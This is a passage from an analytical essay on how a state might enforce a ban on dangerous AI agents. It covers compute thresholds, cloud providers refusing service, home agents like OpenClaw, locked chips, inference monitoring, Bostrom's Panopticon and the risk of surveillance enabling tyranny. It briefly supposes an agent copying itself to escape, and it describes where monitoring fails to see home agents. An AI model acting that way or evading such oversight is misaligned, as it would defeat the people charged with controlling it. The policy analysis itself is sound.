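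That small number depends on the high threshold. The eight open-weight models that outscored GPT-4 each took about 1.1 to 1.6 million chip-hours on the same arithmetic, so none of their developers would have received even the first warning. A lower threshold would catch them, but it would have to keep falling as the cost of a given ability falls. At $2 per chip-hour, a $1,000 training run uses 500 chip-hours. A threshold that low would cover a great many small companies, students and hobbyists, and people would have to go through the checks to use the cloud at all.

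### From checking customers to refusing them

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a wider role for cloud companies. The companies would protect their customers' model weights from theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify some of what customers told regulators, and enforce the rules by refusing service. A provider could turn away a developer that lacked a licence, decline to run an unlicensed model, or shut down a system spreading from machine to machine.

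Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could probably tell large training runs from inference and measure the compute each used, using information they mostly have already. Providers could not tell which data a customer was training on, or whether it had run a required safety test, without access to its code and data. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which encrypts customers' work so that even the provider can't read it. Heim and colleagues hope customers could eventually use it to prove specific facts about a training run while keeping the rest secret, but this needs more research.

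Some of the largest cloud companies, such as Google, also build AI models. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's use of its own machines, which closes a loophole. But a company has little incentive to report itself, so the regulator would still have to inspect these companies directly.

The United States briefly moved in this direction. A 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who were training highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

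Both proposals concentrate on training and large-scale use, so they would miss most people who built an agent by running an existing model in a loop. Such an agent may use very little compute, and an owner who uses a closed model may never rent a chip. The useful supplier to regulate in that case is the AI company that runs the model, because it receives every request. It could require customers to hold a licence if their requests came in the long, automated sequences typical of agents. But it would have to examine what customers were doing in much more detail than a cloud company that only counts chip-hours.

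### Control points and builders

How hard a ban is to enforce therefore depends on the number of independent control points as well as the number of builders. Suppose a million people can afford to train a banned agent, but must all rent chips from one of three cloud companies. The state can supervise three companies closely by placing auditors in their offices, testing their checks with false applications and fining them heavily for failures. If the million people own suitable machines instead, the state has to supervise a million separate places.

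The number of builders still matters because it determines how good the checks at the control points must be. If each of the million has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting to build an agent in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is about 63%. The three companies would have to stop about 99% of attempts to keep the yearly chance of a completed violation at 1%. Concentration makes that standard easier to reach, since an improvement to one company's checks applies to all of its customers at once. But anyone who finds a way past those checks can tell others, who can all use it until the company notices.

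Bostrom made a similar proposal for machines that make DNA to order, which are useful in research but could also be used to make a dangerous virus. He suggested that governments could have a small number of closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine. Researchers would still get their DNA, but a company could check each order against the genetic sequences of known pathogens and refuse it if it matched.

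The equivalent for AI is to keep capable models on their developers' servers and let people send requests. Publishing the weights is like selling everyone the machine. DNA orders are easier to judge, however, because a provider can read the exact sequence a customer wants. A cloud company knows only how many chips the customer used, and even an AI company that reads every request may not know what the requests accomplish together.

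Bostrom offers this as partial protection against some dangerous technologies. It would not help once the necessary materials were widely available, like the glass and batteries in his hypothetical about bombs that are easy to make. For AI, that point comes when many people have both a copy of a dangerous agent's weights and a machine that can run it.

### Citizens' band radio and drones

Two American technologies went from a small group of users to a very large one, and regulators responded differently.

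Citizens' band (CB) radio lets people talk over short distances without training, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required each user to have a licence. In the mid-1970s lorry drivers began using the radios to find fuel and warn each other about speed traps, and the public followed. At the peak the FCC received hundreds of thousands of applications a month, and many people did not bother to apply. In 1982 Congress allowed the FCC to drop individual licences, and the FCC did so in 1983.

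The FCC kept limits on the power of CB radios and required manufacturers to have them approved before sale. It had also banned the sale of amplifiers for boosting CB signals. The FCC thus shifted its controls from millions of users to a much smaller number of manufacturers. Some people still used illegal amplifiers, but the FCC could tolerate that because they usually only interfered with a neighbour's television. A state that believed a single rogue agent could be catastrophic could not tolerate similar violations.

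The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added controls as the number of drones grew. From December 2015 it required owners of drones over 250 grams to register. A court ruled in 2017 that the agency had no authority to apply this to hobbyists, but Congress restored the rule later that year. Registration records who owns a drone but does not help much when an unknown one appears over an airport. The FAA therefore also required most registered drones to broadcast an identification code, their position and the position of the pilot's controls, and it began to enforce this fully in 2024. Manufacturers build the transmitter into new drones, and owners of older ones can attach a small one.

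Registering drones and making them broadcast their identities helps mainly with careless people who follow rules. Someone planning an attack can build a drone without a transmitter, but police can at least see that a drone in the air isn't broadcasting. An unregistered AI agent on a private computer may leave no comparable sign. Its traffic can look like an ordinary user's, and its owner can remove any identifying code from his own software. Both precedents suggest that if ordinary people take up agents in large numbers, regulators will turn to device makers for help. That would be much harder for AI, because the dangerous part is a file that people can copy without a manufacturer once it is public.

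### Objections to licensing

Licensing may protect the existing leaders from competition, because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that small ones can't. Large companies also know more about the technology than their regulators and can steer the rules in their own favour, which is known as regulatory capture. Even disclosure rules can put small companies at a disadvantage if they differ from state to state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that differing state laws would be especially costly for smaller businesses and might drive some services out of certain states. His association represents technology companies, which have their own reasons to prefer a single national standard, but the point is sound because compliance has fixed costs,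 which weigh more heavily on small businesses.

The usual remedy is to exempt small firms, roughly as New York's revenue threshold does. This works for rules about the most advanced models, which only rich companies can train. But a ban on agents with a given ability can't exempt small firms that can build them, and there will be more such firms as costs fall. Regulators could instead lower the cost of compliance by paying for audits from public funds, and guard against regulatory capture by hiring their own experts. Egan and Heim also suggest rewards for whistleblowers. These measures would reduce large companies' advantage but not remove it.

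Firms might also move to countries with weaker rules, so both cloud proposals call for international agreement. One model from banking is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989. It sets standards, including know-your-customer rules, and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Customers from those countries then face extra checks elsewhere. The United States has particular influence over AI because American companies own most of the largest data centres and the government can threaten to withhold chips. Egan and Heim warn against using that influence too bluntly. Banning Chinese customers from American clouds, for example, would encourage China to build its own. A provider that keeps a customer can see how much compute the customer uses and cut off access at any time.

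In the United States, the First Amendment may limit what a licence can cover. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, so a licence to publish an agent's code would be vulnerable to challenge. Courts have not settled whether model weights, which people cannot read as they read code, would receive the same protection. The court in *Junger* also accepted that the government may sometimes regulate what code does. A licence to rent out large amounts of compute, or to operate an agent that trades on the stock market, would therefore be easier to defend than a licence to publish. This again favours enforcing a ban through suppliers, but it leaves the free circulation of published models largely outside the law's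 reach.

Some builders will not apply for a licence. As long as they need thousands of chips or access to a closed model, a supplier can ask to see a licence and refuse anyone without one. A firm with its own machines is harder to find, but it still has employees, customers and tax records, and a dismissed engineer may report it. A person running a downloaded model at home may have none of these and does not need a supplier's permission.

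## Millions of individuals: what monitoring would have to see

When someone runs an agent at home on a downloaded model, the state can learn about it only by watching the computer, its internet connection or the person. Many people already run agents on their own computers. None of these agents is known to be capable of irreparable harm, but they give an idea of what enforcers would have to look for.

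### Agents in private homes in 2026

The best-known home agent is OpenClaw, a free program released in November 2025 that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. By August 2026, it had more than 370,000 GitHub stars, which are a kind of public bookmark on the software site, according to Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between late January and late April 2026. A language model picked out about 187,000 in which the writer described using or trying to use the program. Neither figure gives the number of users, because one person can write many posts and people star programs they never install.

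OpenClaw supplies the loop and the tools, and the user chooses the model. The reviewer in TweakTown's *OpenClaw* ran both the program and a model on a small home computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, explains that the program can act without asking and by default checks for scheduled tasks every 30 minutes. Users can give it control of their files, browser, email and calendar. He also quotes a joke about people who buy a $600 Mac mini, Apple's smallest desktop computer, to run an agent that handles very little email.

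Manufacturers now sell computers for this purpose. Apple promoted its new Mac minis for "always-on agentic computing" (AsiaOne, *Apple wants the new Mac mini to be your always-on AI agent*, 2026). Coombes, in *Looking for a mini PC for work or running a local LLM?*, lists five small computers on sale in November 2026 for $779 to $4,699.

Some of these agents still depend on an AI company. OpenClaw's documentation, for example, recommended one of Anthropic's closed models. A supplier cannot stop users who rely entirely on models they run themselves, and it is unclear how many do.

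### Time, visibility and resemblance to lawful use

Bostrom writes that a state's ability to intercept a dangerous act depends on how long the act takes, how easy it is to observe, and whether observers can tell it apart from conduct the state does not want to forbid.

Someone training a model at home with eight H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, the upper limit in the draft treaty described earlier. Building an agent from a finished model is much faster. At 100 megabits a second, a 40-gigabyte model, which fits on a good home computer, downloads in under an hour, and a one-terabyte model in about 22 hours. Connecting the model to tools with a published program might take an evening. Police would therefore have about a day to interrupt the builder.

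They would have more time if the agent needed weeks to do serious damage, for example because it first had to earn money. But an agent able to copy itself to other computers might escape before anyone reached its owner. Barnett mentions a report from the research organisation RAND on extreme responses to such an agent, including shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He thinks even these might fail.

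AI agents running on home computers are also hard to detect from outside. A Mac mini with Apple's M5 Pro chip draws at most 145 watts, and a powerful graphics card for a desktop PC draws 360, according to Engadget's *Is the Mac mini a good pick for local AI?* Satellites and electricity records help inspectors find large data centres but can't help them find these home computers.

Some owners reveal themselves online. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports that more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the public internet in late March 2026. Attackers could have taken over at least 15,000 of them through known flaws. The part of OpenClaw that receives messages should be reachable only from the user's own computer, but many owners had misconfigured it or opened it on purpose. Enforcers could find these installations quickly but would miss properly configured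 ones, and a person planning an attack has more reason than most to be careful.

The hardest problem is that an agent's activity looks like lawful computer use. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw can send emails, control a web browser, manage appointments and handle files, all of which its owner does too. Heavy use of AI models at home isn't evidence of an agent either. In *Ditching the cloud for local AI*, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes processing millions of tokens, or fragments of words, each day on two small computers to save on fees. Others run models at home to keep their data private. Police could learn much more by seizing a computer, since OpenClaw keeps a lasting memory, but they would first need a reason to suspect the computer's owner.

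The wording of the ban affects how hard monitoring is. If the law forbade every agent, finding OpenClaw in use would be enough to prove a violation, but a very large number of harmless people would be criminals. If it forbade only agents above some level of ability, most of those people would be innocent, but the same program could be legal with one model and illegal with another, so an officer would have to identify the model and perhaps test it.

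### Limits on chips and registers of computers

The least intrusive measure is a limit on how many AI chips a person may own without supervision. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, suggest a limit of around eight H100s. On If Anyone Builds It, the book's website, they acknowledge that something would be lost. But nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so few people would notice the rule. They also argue that nobody should try to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes dangerous, because everyone would die if the limit were too high, whereas a limit that was too low would only slow a few people's progress on interesting projects.

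This is a good argument for caution if they are right about the danger, but it doesn't justify a limit of eight chips in particular. The same reasoning would support a limit of four, or one, as training became more efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares also advocate a research ban because they expect that building AI will not always require enormous computing power. Even if governments banned new language models and huge data centres, people could study existing models and might find more efficient methods that escape monitoring.

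A chip limit would catch someone building a private cluster to train a large model. It would miss nearly everyone who runs a trained model, since a leading model needs only a few GPUs and smaller ones run on ordinary computers. If the limit counted only data-centre chips, it might also miss some training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Buys Thousands Of Mac Minis Triggering Shortages* relays a report that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Apple desktops to train agents that operate computers. Legislators could cover such machines by limiting total computing power instead. Barnett suggests that a limit on memory might help against training spread across many small clusters.

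The next step would be to register computers or their chips. Barnett proposes that new AI chips should work only if they can securely prove where they are, and that governments should limit direct sales to small buyers and promote cloud access instead. Applying the location rule to home computers would mean tracking people, because a laptop is usually with its owner, whereas a data-centre chip's location is the address of a building.

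A register would help police trace a computer after an incident or notice that someone had bought fifty. It would miss machines sold before the rule took effect and would not record what any machine was doing. As with drones, registration would mostly help with people willing to follow the rules.

### Computers that refuse forbidden programs

A computer could enforce part of a ban without reporting anything about its owner. The usual method is code signing. An authorised body checks a program and adds a digital signature that nobody else can produce, and the chip runs the program only if the signature is valid. Phones and games consoles already work in much the same way, and most of their owners hardly notice. Supporters would apply code signing only to fast AI chips, so the legal duties would fall on a few chip makers.

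Such a chip would stop someone who downloaded a known forbidden model and tried to run it on a new machine. It would be much worse at telling an agent from a service, because both can use the same weights. If an approved model were good enough to power a banned agent, the chip would also have to check the program connecting the model to tools. Such programs are short, and people write new ones all the time. If each needed a signature, anyone writing software for their own computer would need permission.

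Older computers would be another gap, since they would keep running unsigned programs for years. It may also be hard to decide which chips to cover. Apple builds AI accelerators into every core of the M6 chip's graphics processor, and its desktop chips share one pool of memory between graphics and ordinary computing. A rule for "AI chips" would therefore either cover an everyday home computer or exempt a machine that Apple sells for running agents.

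People who dislike locked phones can now buy an open computer, and a legal requirement would take that choice away. Whoever controlled the signatures could also block programs unrelated to agents. Still, the requirement seems the most promising way to enforce a ban in private homes without watching everyone, because lawful users would reveal nothing about what they did. It would have to be in place before dangerous models were widely available, and would work best against specific models that governments had agreed to forbid.

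### Watching networks and models

Internet providers could look for signs of forbidden activity in the traffic they carry. Barnett suggests that providers might recognise the data transfers typical of a training run spread over many sites, though competent opponents could defeat this. Agents are harder to recognise because they visit websites and send emails as people do. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider usually sees only which computers are communicating and how much data they exchange. The provider cannot see the model's reasoning, which happens inside the owner's computer.

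To learn what a model was doing, enforcers would have to monitor inference. An AI company can do this for models on its own servers, but on a private computer, the machine itself would have to check what it was running and send reports to someone. Barnett describes systems that would detect prohibited tasks, such as designing biological weapons, and others that would verify that chips ran only approved models. He warns that containing a dangerous model this way might be prohibitively difficult, because governments would have to monitor every small cluster able to run it. He thinks that if someone published a model that could run on unmonitored machines, stopping people from using it could become effectively impossible.

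Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, reach a similar conclusion about people who might use AI to make weapons of mass destruction. They argue that once capable models can run on local hardware, the chance of detecting misuse or verifying what a model is for has "gone out the window". This is too strong for the largest models, which still need more memory than most people have at home, but about right for models that fit on a desktop computer. Among other remedies, they propose a tax on AI products that rises with the danger each poses, to encourage developers to keep the most dangerous models private. Such a tax might prevent a release, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

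Monitoring private inference would also mean reading an enormous amount of text. In a test that Engadget cites, a Mac mini running a small model generated about 67 tokens a second. Running continuously, it would produce 5.8 million tokens a day, and 5 million such machines would produce 29 trillion. Only other AI systems could read that much. They would also read medical questions, private letters and business plans, including those of people who had chosen a local model for privacy. Software on each computer could expose less by reading the text there and reporting only suspected violations, but it would have to make very few mistakes.

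### The High-tech Panopticon

The most intrusive measure is to watch people themselves. Bostrom describes what this might look like in a vignette called "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI systems interpret the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send police or a drone.

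People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both people and AI systems watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how such a system could be used. He offers the details only as illustrations and does not say whether anyone should build the system.

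Bostrom observes that the authorities in this world would not need to break codes, because they could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. This works better against secret messages than against agents, because an agent can work for days while nobody types and the screen is dark. The tag would record the owner setting up the agent, which might look like an hour of ordinary computer use. After that, the tag would show a small box on a shelf. Enforcers who relied on tags would probably still have to monitor the computer.

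Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to about $140, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, when he published the paper, so the total would be about $1.1 trillion. That is about 1.2% of that year's world GDP at market prices, which was $87.9 trillion according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2024). At purchasing-power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was $133 trillion according to the World Bank's *The size of the world economy in 2019*, and the share is about 0.8%.

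Bostrom's claim is therefore true only at purchasing-power parity. Market prices better reflect the cost of cameras and data centres, which countries buy on world markets, while purchasing-power parity better reflects the cost of local staff. The difference hardly affects whether the world could afford the system. Bostrom also suggests the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

The $140 is an assumption, and false alarms could make the true figure much higher. Suppose each wearer triggers one false alarm a year and an officer spends ten minutes on it. The world would need about 640,000 officers working 2,000 hours a year. With one false alarm per person per day, it would need 234 million. If the entire $1.1 trillion went to their salaries, with nothing left for equipment, each officer would earn about $4,700 a year.

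In a note, Bostrom suggests a partial version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. At $140 each, tagging 5 million people would cost only $700 million a year. But the list would have to include almost everyone who would build an agent. If it omitted one violator in ten, tags could stop at most 90% of attempts, far below the 99.8% in the earlier calculation.

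### False alarms

Suppose again that 5 million people can build a banned agent and five of them do so in a given year. Suppose also that a monitor flags all five but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent people. It will then flag about 5,000 innocent people along with the five guilty ones. Because violators are so rare, someone it flags has only about a 0.1% chance of being guilty.

The state may not know who the 5 million are, since anyone with a good home computer and some patience might be one of them. It might then monitor everyone. If there were still only five violators, extending the monitor to 8 billion people would add millions of false alarms without catching any more violators.

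| People monitored | Innocent people flagged if the monitor is wrong about 1 in 1,000 | Innocent people flagged if it is wrong about 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5,000 | 5 |
| 8 billion | 8 million | 8,000 |

These figures assume that the monitor checks each person once a year. If it checked everyone daily, with the same one-in-1,000 error rate and independent mistakes, it would flag about 31% of innocent people at least once during the year, or about 1.5 million of the original 5 million.

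How much this matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. A second check could clear most of them. If it wrongly confirmed only one innocent person in 100, about 50 innocent people would remain under suspicion along with the five guilty ones, so about 9% of those remaining would be guilty. But the second check would have to use different evidence, because someone who runs a lawful trading program all night might otherwise look suspicious to both checks for the same reason. The second check would also usually be more intrusive, because somebody would have to question the owner or examine the computer.

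Bostrom suggests that the public could do some of the checking. The system would send an anonymised video to 100 randomly chosen citizens and pass it to the authorities if at least ten thought it deserved investigation. This might work for someone assembling a bomb, but it is hard to see how strangers could tell from a video of someone typing that the person was building a banned agent.

Enforcers could reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more violators. A state that had to stop 499 attempts out of 500 could not lower the sensitivity much. A smaller share of the people flagged would be innocent if many people broke the ban through carelessness. With 500 violators among the 5 million, about one flagged person in 11 would be guilty, though the state would also have 100 times as many agents to stop.

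People might accept more mistakes if they were frightened enough. In his story of easily made nuclear bombs, Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With five violators, that ratio would allow 500 innocent prisoners, so a monitor could be wrong about one person in 10,000 if it watched 5 million people, but only about one in 16 million if it watched the world. Bostrom also mentions a policy of imprisoning anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. The one-in-1,000 monitor would not meet that standard, because a person it flagged would have only a 0.1% chance of being a violator. A milder policy would keep suspects away from the necessary equipment, which under a ban on agents would mean taking away the suspects' computers.

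### Whether a state would keep the ban

A government that can enforce a ban only through mass surveillance can give up the ban instead. The United States largely did this with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. Bostrom notes that several American agencies tried and failed to block the publication and use of strong encryption methods developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

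In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe how the US government tried to restrict encryption. It limited exports of encryption software, proposed that such software include a "backdoor" that would always let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials did not search every home computer for encryption programs.

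A ban on agents could end the same way. A government might decide that searching millions of homes was worse than tolerating the agents in them. The software is already public, many people enjoy using it, and companies make money from the computers that run it. Opponents of a ban would also cite *Junger v. Daley*, the source code case described earlier, which arose from the encryption controls.

But a government can tolerate encryption because each criminal who uses it does limited harm. If police can't read a suspect's messages, they can still question witnesses and examine bank records, and they can try again with the next suspect. If an agent did irreparable harm, trying again would be too late. Encryption also protects its users from criminals, whereas a dangerous agent might mainly endanger others. How readily a government should give up a ban on agents therefore depends on how well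 defences can contain a dangerous agent.

Other countries would also have more reason to object to a state that permitted dangerous agents than to one that permits strong encryption, which does its neighbours little harm, because the agents would put everyone at risk. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to monitor its citizens closely enough, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other countries might press a state to keep the ban even if its own voters wanted to drop it.

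Governments have sometimes responded to a new technology with more surveillance. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that dynamite terrorism helped expand FBI surveillance. How governments respond to agents may depend on the first serious incidents. Politicians will probably drop the ban or stop enforcing it if home-built agents do little visible harm, but voters may demand monitoring if one causes a disaster from which the country recovers. Bostrom thinks that without such clear warnings, the political will for strong prevention may never appear. Even with that will, he expects a system like the Panopticon to take many years to build, so a government that waited for a disaster would be unable to enforce its ban for years afterward.

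Kapoor and Narayanan expect that restricting access to AI will become increasingly demanding, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They ask supporters of such restrictions how far they would go. Shavit excluded personal computers from his scheme on ethical grounds, and Scher and colleagues also think it would be wrong to monitor them. A ban with this limit would lose much of its force once a home computer was enough to build a dangerous agent.

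A ban could still do some good without monitoring private computers. A government could forbid companies to sell banned agents, remove advertisements for them, and prosecute people who ran them openly. That would discourage many careless builders, but it would not stop a determined builder who kept quiet.

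## Whether protective surveillance would become a tool of tyranny

A surveillance system that could find every forbidden agent in a private home could also find every dissident. Critics call this danger turnkey totalitarianism, because a later ruler could use a system that a government built for limited purposes to exert total control without building anything new.

### Origins of the phrase

The phrase "turnkey totalitarian state" comes from arguments about the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States. In March 2012 *Wired* published a report by James Bamford on a $2 billion data centre that the agency was building in Utah. Bamford expected the centre to store emails, phone calls, searches and parking receipts. A former NSA official held his thumb and forefinger close together and told him, "We are, like, that far from a turnkey totalitarian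 state." The digital-rights group EFF (2012) repeated the remark in its account of the centre. TheBlaze (2012) identifies the official as Binney and reports that he had unsuccessfully proposed an automated system of warrants to keep the agency within the constitution.

In 1975 Senator Frank Church led an investigation which found that the NSA and other agencies had spied on anti-war protesters, civil rights activists and political opponents. He warned that the agencies' capability could at any time "be turned around on the American people", according to a timeline by EFF.

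In June 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Julian Sanchez wrote a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. He imagined a law that put cameras in every home but let police switch them on only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for many years, he argued, the cameras would be hard to remove and would give too much power to anyone who later wanted to use them against the public, whether out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment.

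Salon ran Sanchez's argument the day after his post under the headline *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013). Some later writers credited him with the phrase, though his post did not use the word "turnkey". Bostrom quotes the passage about the cameras in his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis and adds that developing such a system carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key.

### Abuse, widening use and capture

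Officials may abuse a surveillance system even if its stated purpose stays the same. When two writers claimed that critics could not cite a single abuse in 12 years, Sanchez pointed to reports by the Justice Department's inspector general, who had found "widespread and serious" misuse of the FBI's powers to obtain call records. Staff had disregarded the required procedures, made false statements to phone companies and to the court that oversees intelligence surveillance, and improperly acquired journalists' phone records. When the FBI discovered this internally after several years, some superiors tried to conceal it. Sanchez also explained that nobody can count such abuses reliably, because officials who misuse secret information keep quiet about it. Many of the abuses that Church's committee uncovered had stayed hidden from the public for decades.

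The purpose of surveillance may also widen gradually. The Patriot Act, passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let agencies obtain records "relevant to an investigation". Officials later argued that all American phone records were relevant, because some of them would probably matter to a future investigation. James Sensenbrenner, who helped write the act, objected that Congress had meant targeted information for specific investigations. *Statement of Julian Sanchez* (2013), testimony given to a Senate committee that December, described a pattern emerging across several areas of intelligence work, which began with powers that the public had understood to be limited when Congress granted them.

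Low cost encourages wider use of surveillance even when the law stays the same. Cato Unbound's *Architecture Matters* (2010), an earlier essay by Sanchez, quotes someone who ran a tool for answering police requests. The police loved the tool because it was cheap and easy, and the speaker did not know how to handle the "millions and millions of requests" to come. Sanchez concluded that technical design often determines the amount of surveillance as much as the law does. Bostrom thinks a society could drift close to total surveillance without any great shock, because monitoring has many convenient uses, from targeted advertising to preventing child abuse.

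The most serious danger is capture, in which a ruler takes over the entire system and uses it to make himself impossible to remove. Church thought American intelligence agencies had already made this possible. In a remark reproduced by the College of Wooster, he said that if a dictator ever took charge, the technology could let him impose total tyranny, "and there would be no way to fight back". The Village Voice's *No Place to Hide* quotes him calling this "the abyss from which there is no return". Bostrom agrees that better social control could protect despots from rebellion. In a note, he considers a ruler whose AI police could suppress any resistance and whose robots could replace workers. Such a ruler could kill much of the population without provoking a revolt or wrecking the economy, although Bostrom expects the ruler would usually have less reason to do so.

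A system for finding banned agents could also be used for other purposes. If software on home computers monitored everything that people's AI models read and wrote, an official could use it to read a former partner's letters. A legislature could require it to report copyright infringement, and a ruler could use it to find people planning a protest. An inspector can expose the official, and voters can replace the legislature, but a ruler who controlled the system could dismiss the inspector and spy on the opposition's campaign.

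### The case for building the system in advance

Bostrom argues for building such a system early mainly because a warning may come too late. He imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing an article and a popular blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The government might have days or only hours to respond, but a system like his High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build.

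He suggests that a state could develop the capacity for intrusive surveillance and rapid interception in advance but use very little of it at first. By his definitions, having this capacity would be enough to remove one of the conditions that make the world vulnerable, because that condition depends on whether the state *can* reliably stop individuals.

Bostrom doubts that people would act quickly even against a danger that everybody acknowledged. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that an accident or a crisis could destroy them, and getting rid of most nuclear weapons would have reduced that risk and saved trillions of dollars. Yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. That example concerns cooperation between states, however, and Bostrom observes that states' ability to monitor their own citizens is growing much faster than their ability to cooperate.

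For AI agents, the warning would probably be longer than in the story of the blogger, because models that run on home computers have recently trailed the most advanced models by up to about a year. The Panopticon would take longer than a year to build, but a year may be enough for narrower measures such as locks on new chips. A theft of model weights could remove most of that time.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who writes about threats to civilization, thinks people could anticipate dangerous technologies much better. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* criticises Bostrom for treating invention as blind draws from an urn. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies and the links between them, so that governments could see roughly where the dangerous ones lie. He compares this to a good mechanic finding a fault in a car by knowing how the main groups of parts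 fit together, without knowing every part. A reliable map would weaken the case for a standby system, since governments could wait until a specific danger was only a few years away. Nobody has such a map, and Ćirković accepts that some threats may be extremely hard to predict. He replies that people have often declared a technical problem impossible shortly before somebody solved it. That record supports trying to make a map, but it doesn't justify relying on success.

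### Bostrom's replies to Sanchez

The cameras Sanchez imagines are a standby system, so his objection applies directly to Bostrom's proposal. Bostrom concedes that keeping such a system ready may make oppression more likely.

The objection is also stronger if, as Bostrom assumes, surveillance on this scale takes many years to build. A newly elected tyrant who had to start from nothing might lose office before finishing, and a standby system would save him those years. If the system could be built quickly, the state would have less reason to build it before a catastrophe threatened, and not having one would be less of an obstacle to a tyrant.

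Bostrom's main answer is structured transparency, which means designing the surveillance system to limit what each party can learn and do. The system could run only with permission from several independent bodies. Officials would see only the information relevant to a decision, with names and other details removed where possible. Bostrom thinks clever institutional design, machine learning and cryptography might make the system very effective at its official task and "somewhat resistant" to other uses.

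Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has made a more hopeful case that technology could make surveillance both less intrusive and more accountable. A sniffer dog, for example, indicates whether a suitcase may contain explosives without revealing what else is inside. A monitor for banned agents could similarly report that a computer was running a forbidden model and keep everything else private. The system could also record every search in a log that officials cannot alter, so that outside auditors would see who had searched for what. This would help a great deal against the kind of abuse the inspector general found at the FBI, where superiors tried to rewrite the record afterwards.

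Requiring more bodies to approve a request makes abuse less likely but delay more likely. Suppose a court, a regulator and a privacy commission must all approve before anyone can learn the name of a computer's owner. If each has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request, independently of the others, all three will give in only 0.1% of the time. But if each also has a 5% chance of failing to answer a proper request in time, about 14% of proper requests will fail, while enforcers in the earlier example could miss no more than one attempt in 500. If approval from any two of the three were enough, only 0.7% of proper requests would fail, but 2.8% of improper ones would succeed.

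Those figures assume that the bodies are independent. A ruler who could appoint the heads of all three would need only his own decision. He might also write new software for the same cameras and computers. Cryptography could protect existing recordings, but it could not stop the equipment from making new ones for him. Structured transparency is therefore a good defence against misuse by individual officials but a weaker one against capture by a ruler. Chips that refuse to run forbidden models would be less useful to a tyrant, because they need not report anything about their owners.

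Bostrom himself lists several ways safeguards might fail. People carrying out a well-intentioned project might subvert it, or design flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation. Even if the system worked perfectly, other governments might follow its example without the same democratic safeguards. Binney's experience suggests a more ordinary possibility, that someone designs a safeguard and nobody adopts it.

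Another reply is that building a surveillance system carefully in calm times might reduce the overall risk of tyranny by pre-empting a worse system built in a crisis. The speed with which Congress passed the Patriot Act gives this some support, since frightened, hurried legislators probably write poor safeguards. But the reply works only if the careful system satisfies people when the crisis comes. They may instead demand that the government remove the system's safeguards, which it could do very quickly once the system existed.

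Bostrom's last reply is that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting to protect civilization from destruction, but the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance". He says he has written almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance because they are already well known.

### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

The choice Bostrom leaves open can be written as an inequality. Let r₀ and r₁ be the yearly risk of catastrophe without and with the surveillance system, and t₀ and t₁ the yearly risk of tyranny without and with it. C and T are the losses from a catastrophe and from a tyranny, and K is the ordinary yearly cost, including equipment, salaries, false arrests and lost privacy. The system is worth having only if

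(r₀ − r₁) × C > (t₁ − t₀) × T + K

Suppose the surveillance system would cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, and that a tyranny would be exactly as bad as a catastrophe. Even if it costs nothing to run, the system is then worth having only if it adds less than 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk of tyranny. That limit depends heavily on how bad people think a tyranny would be.

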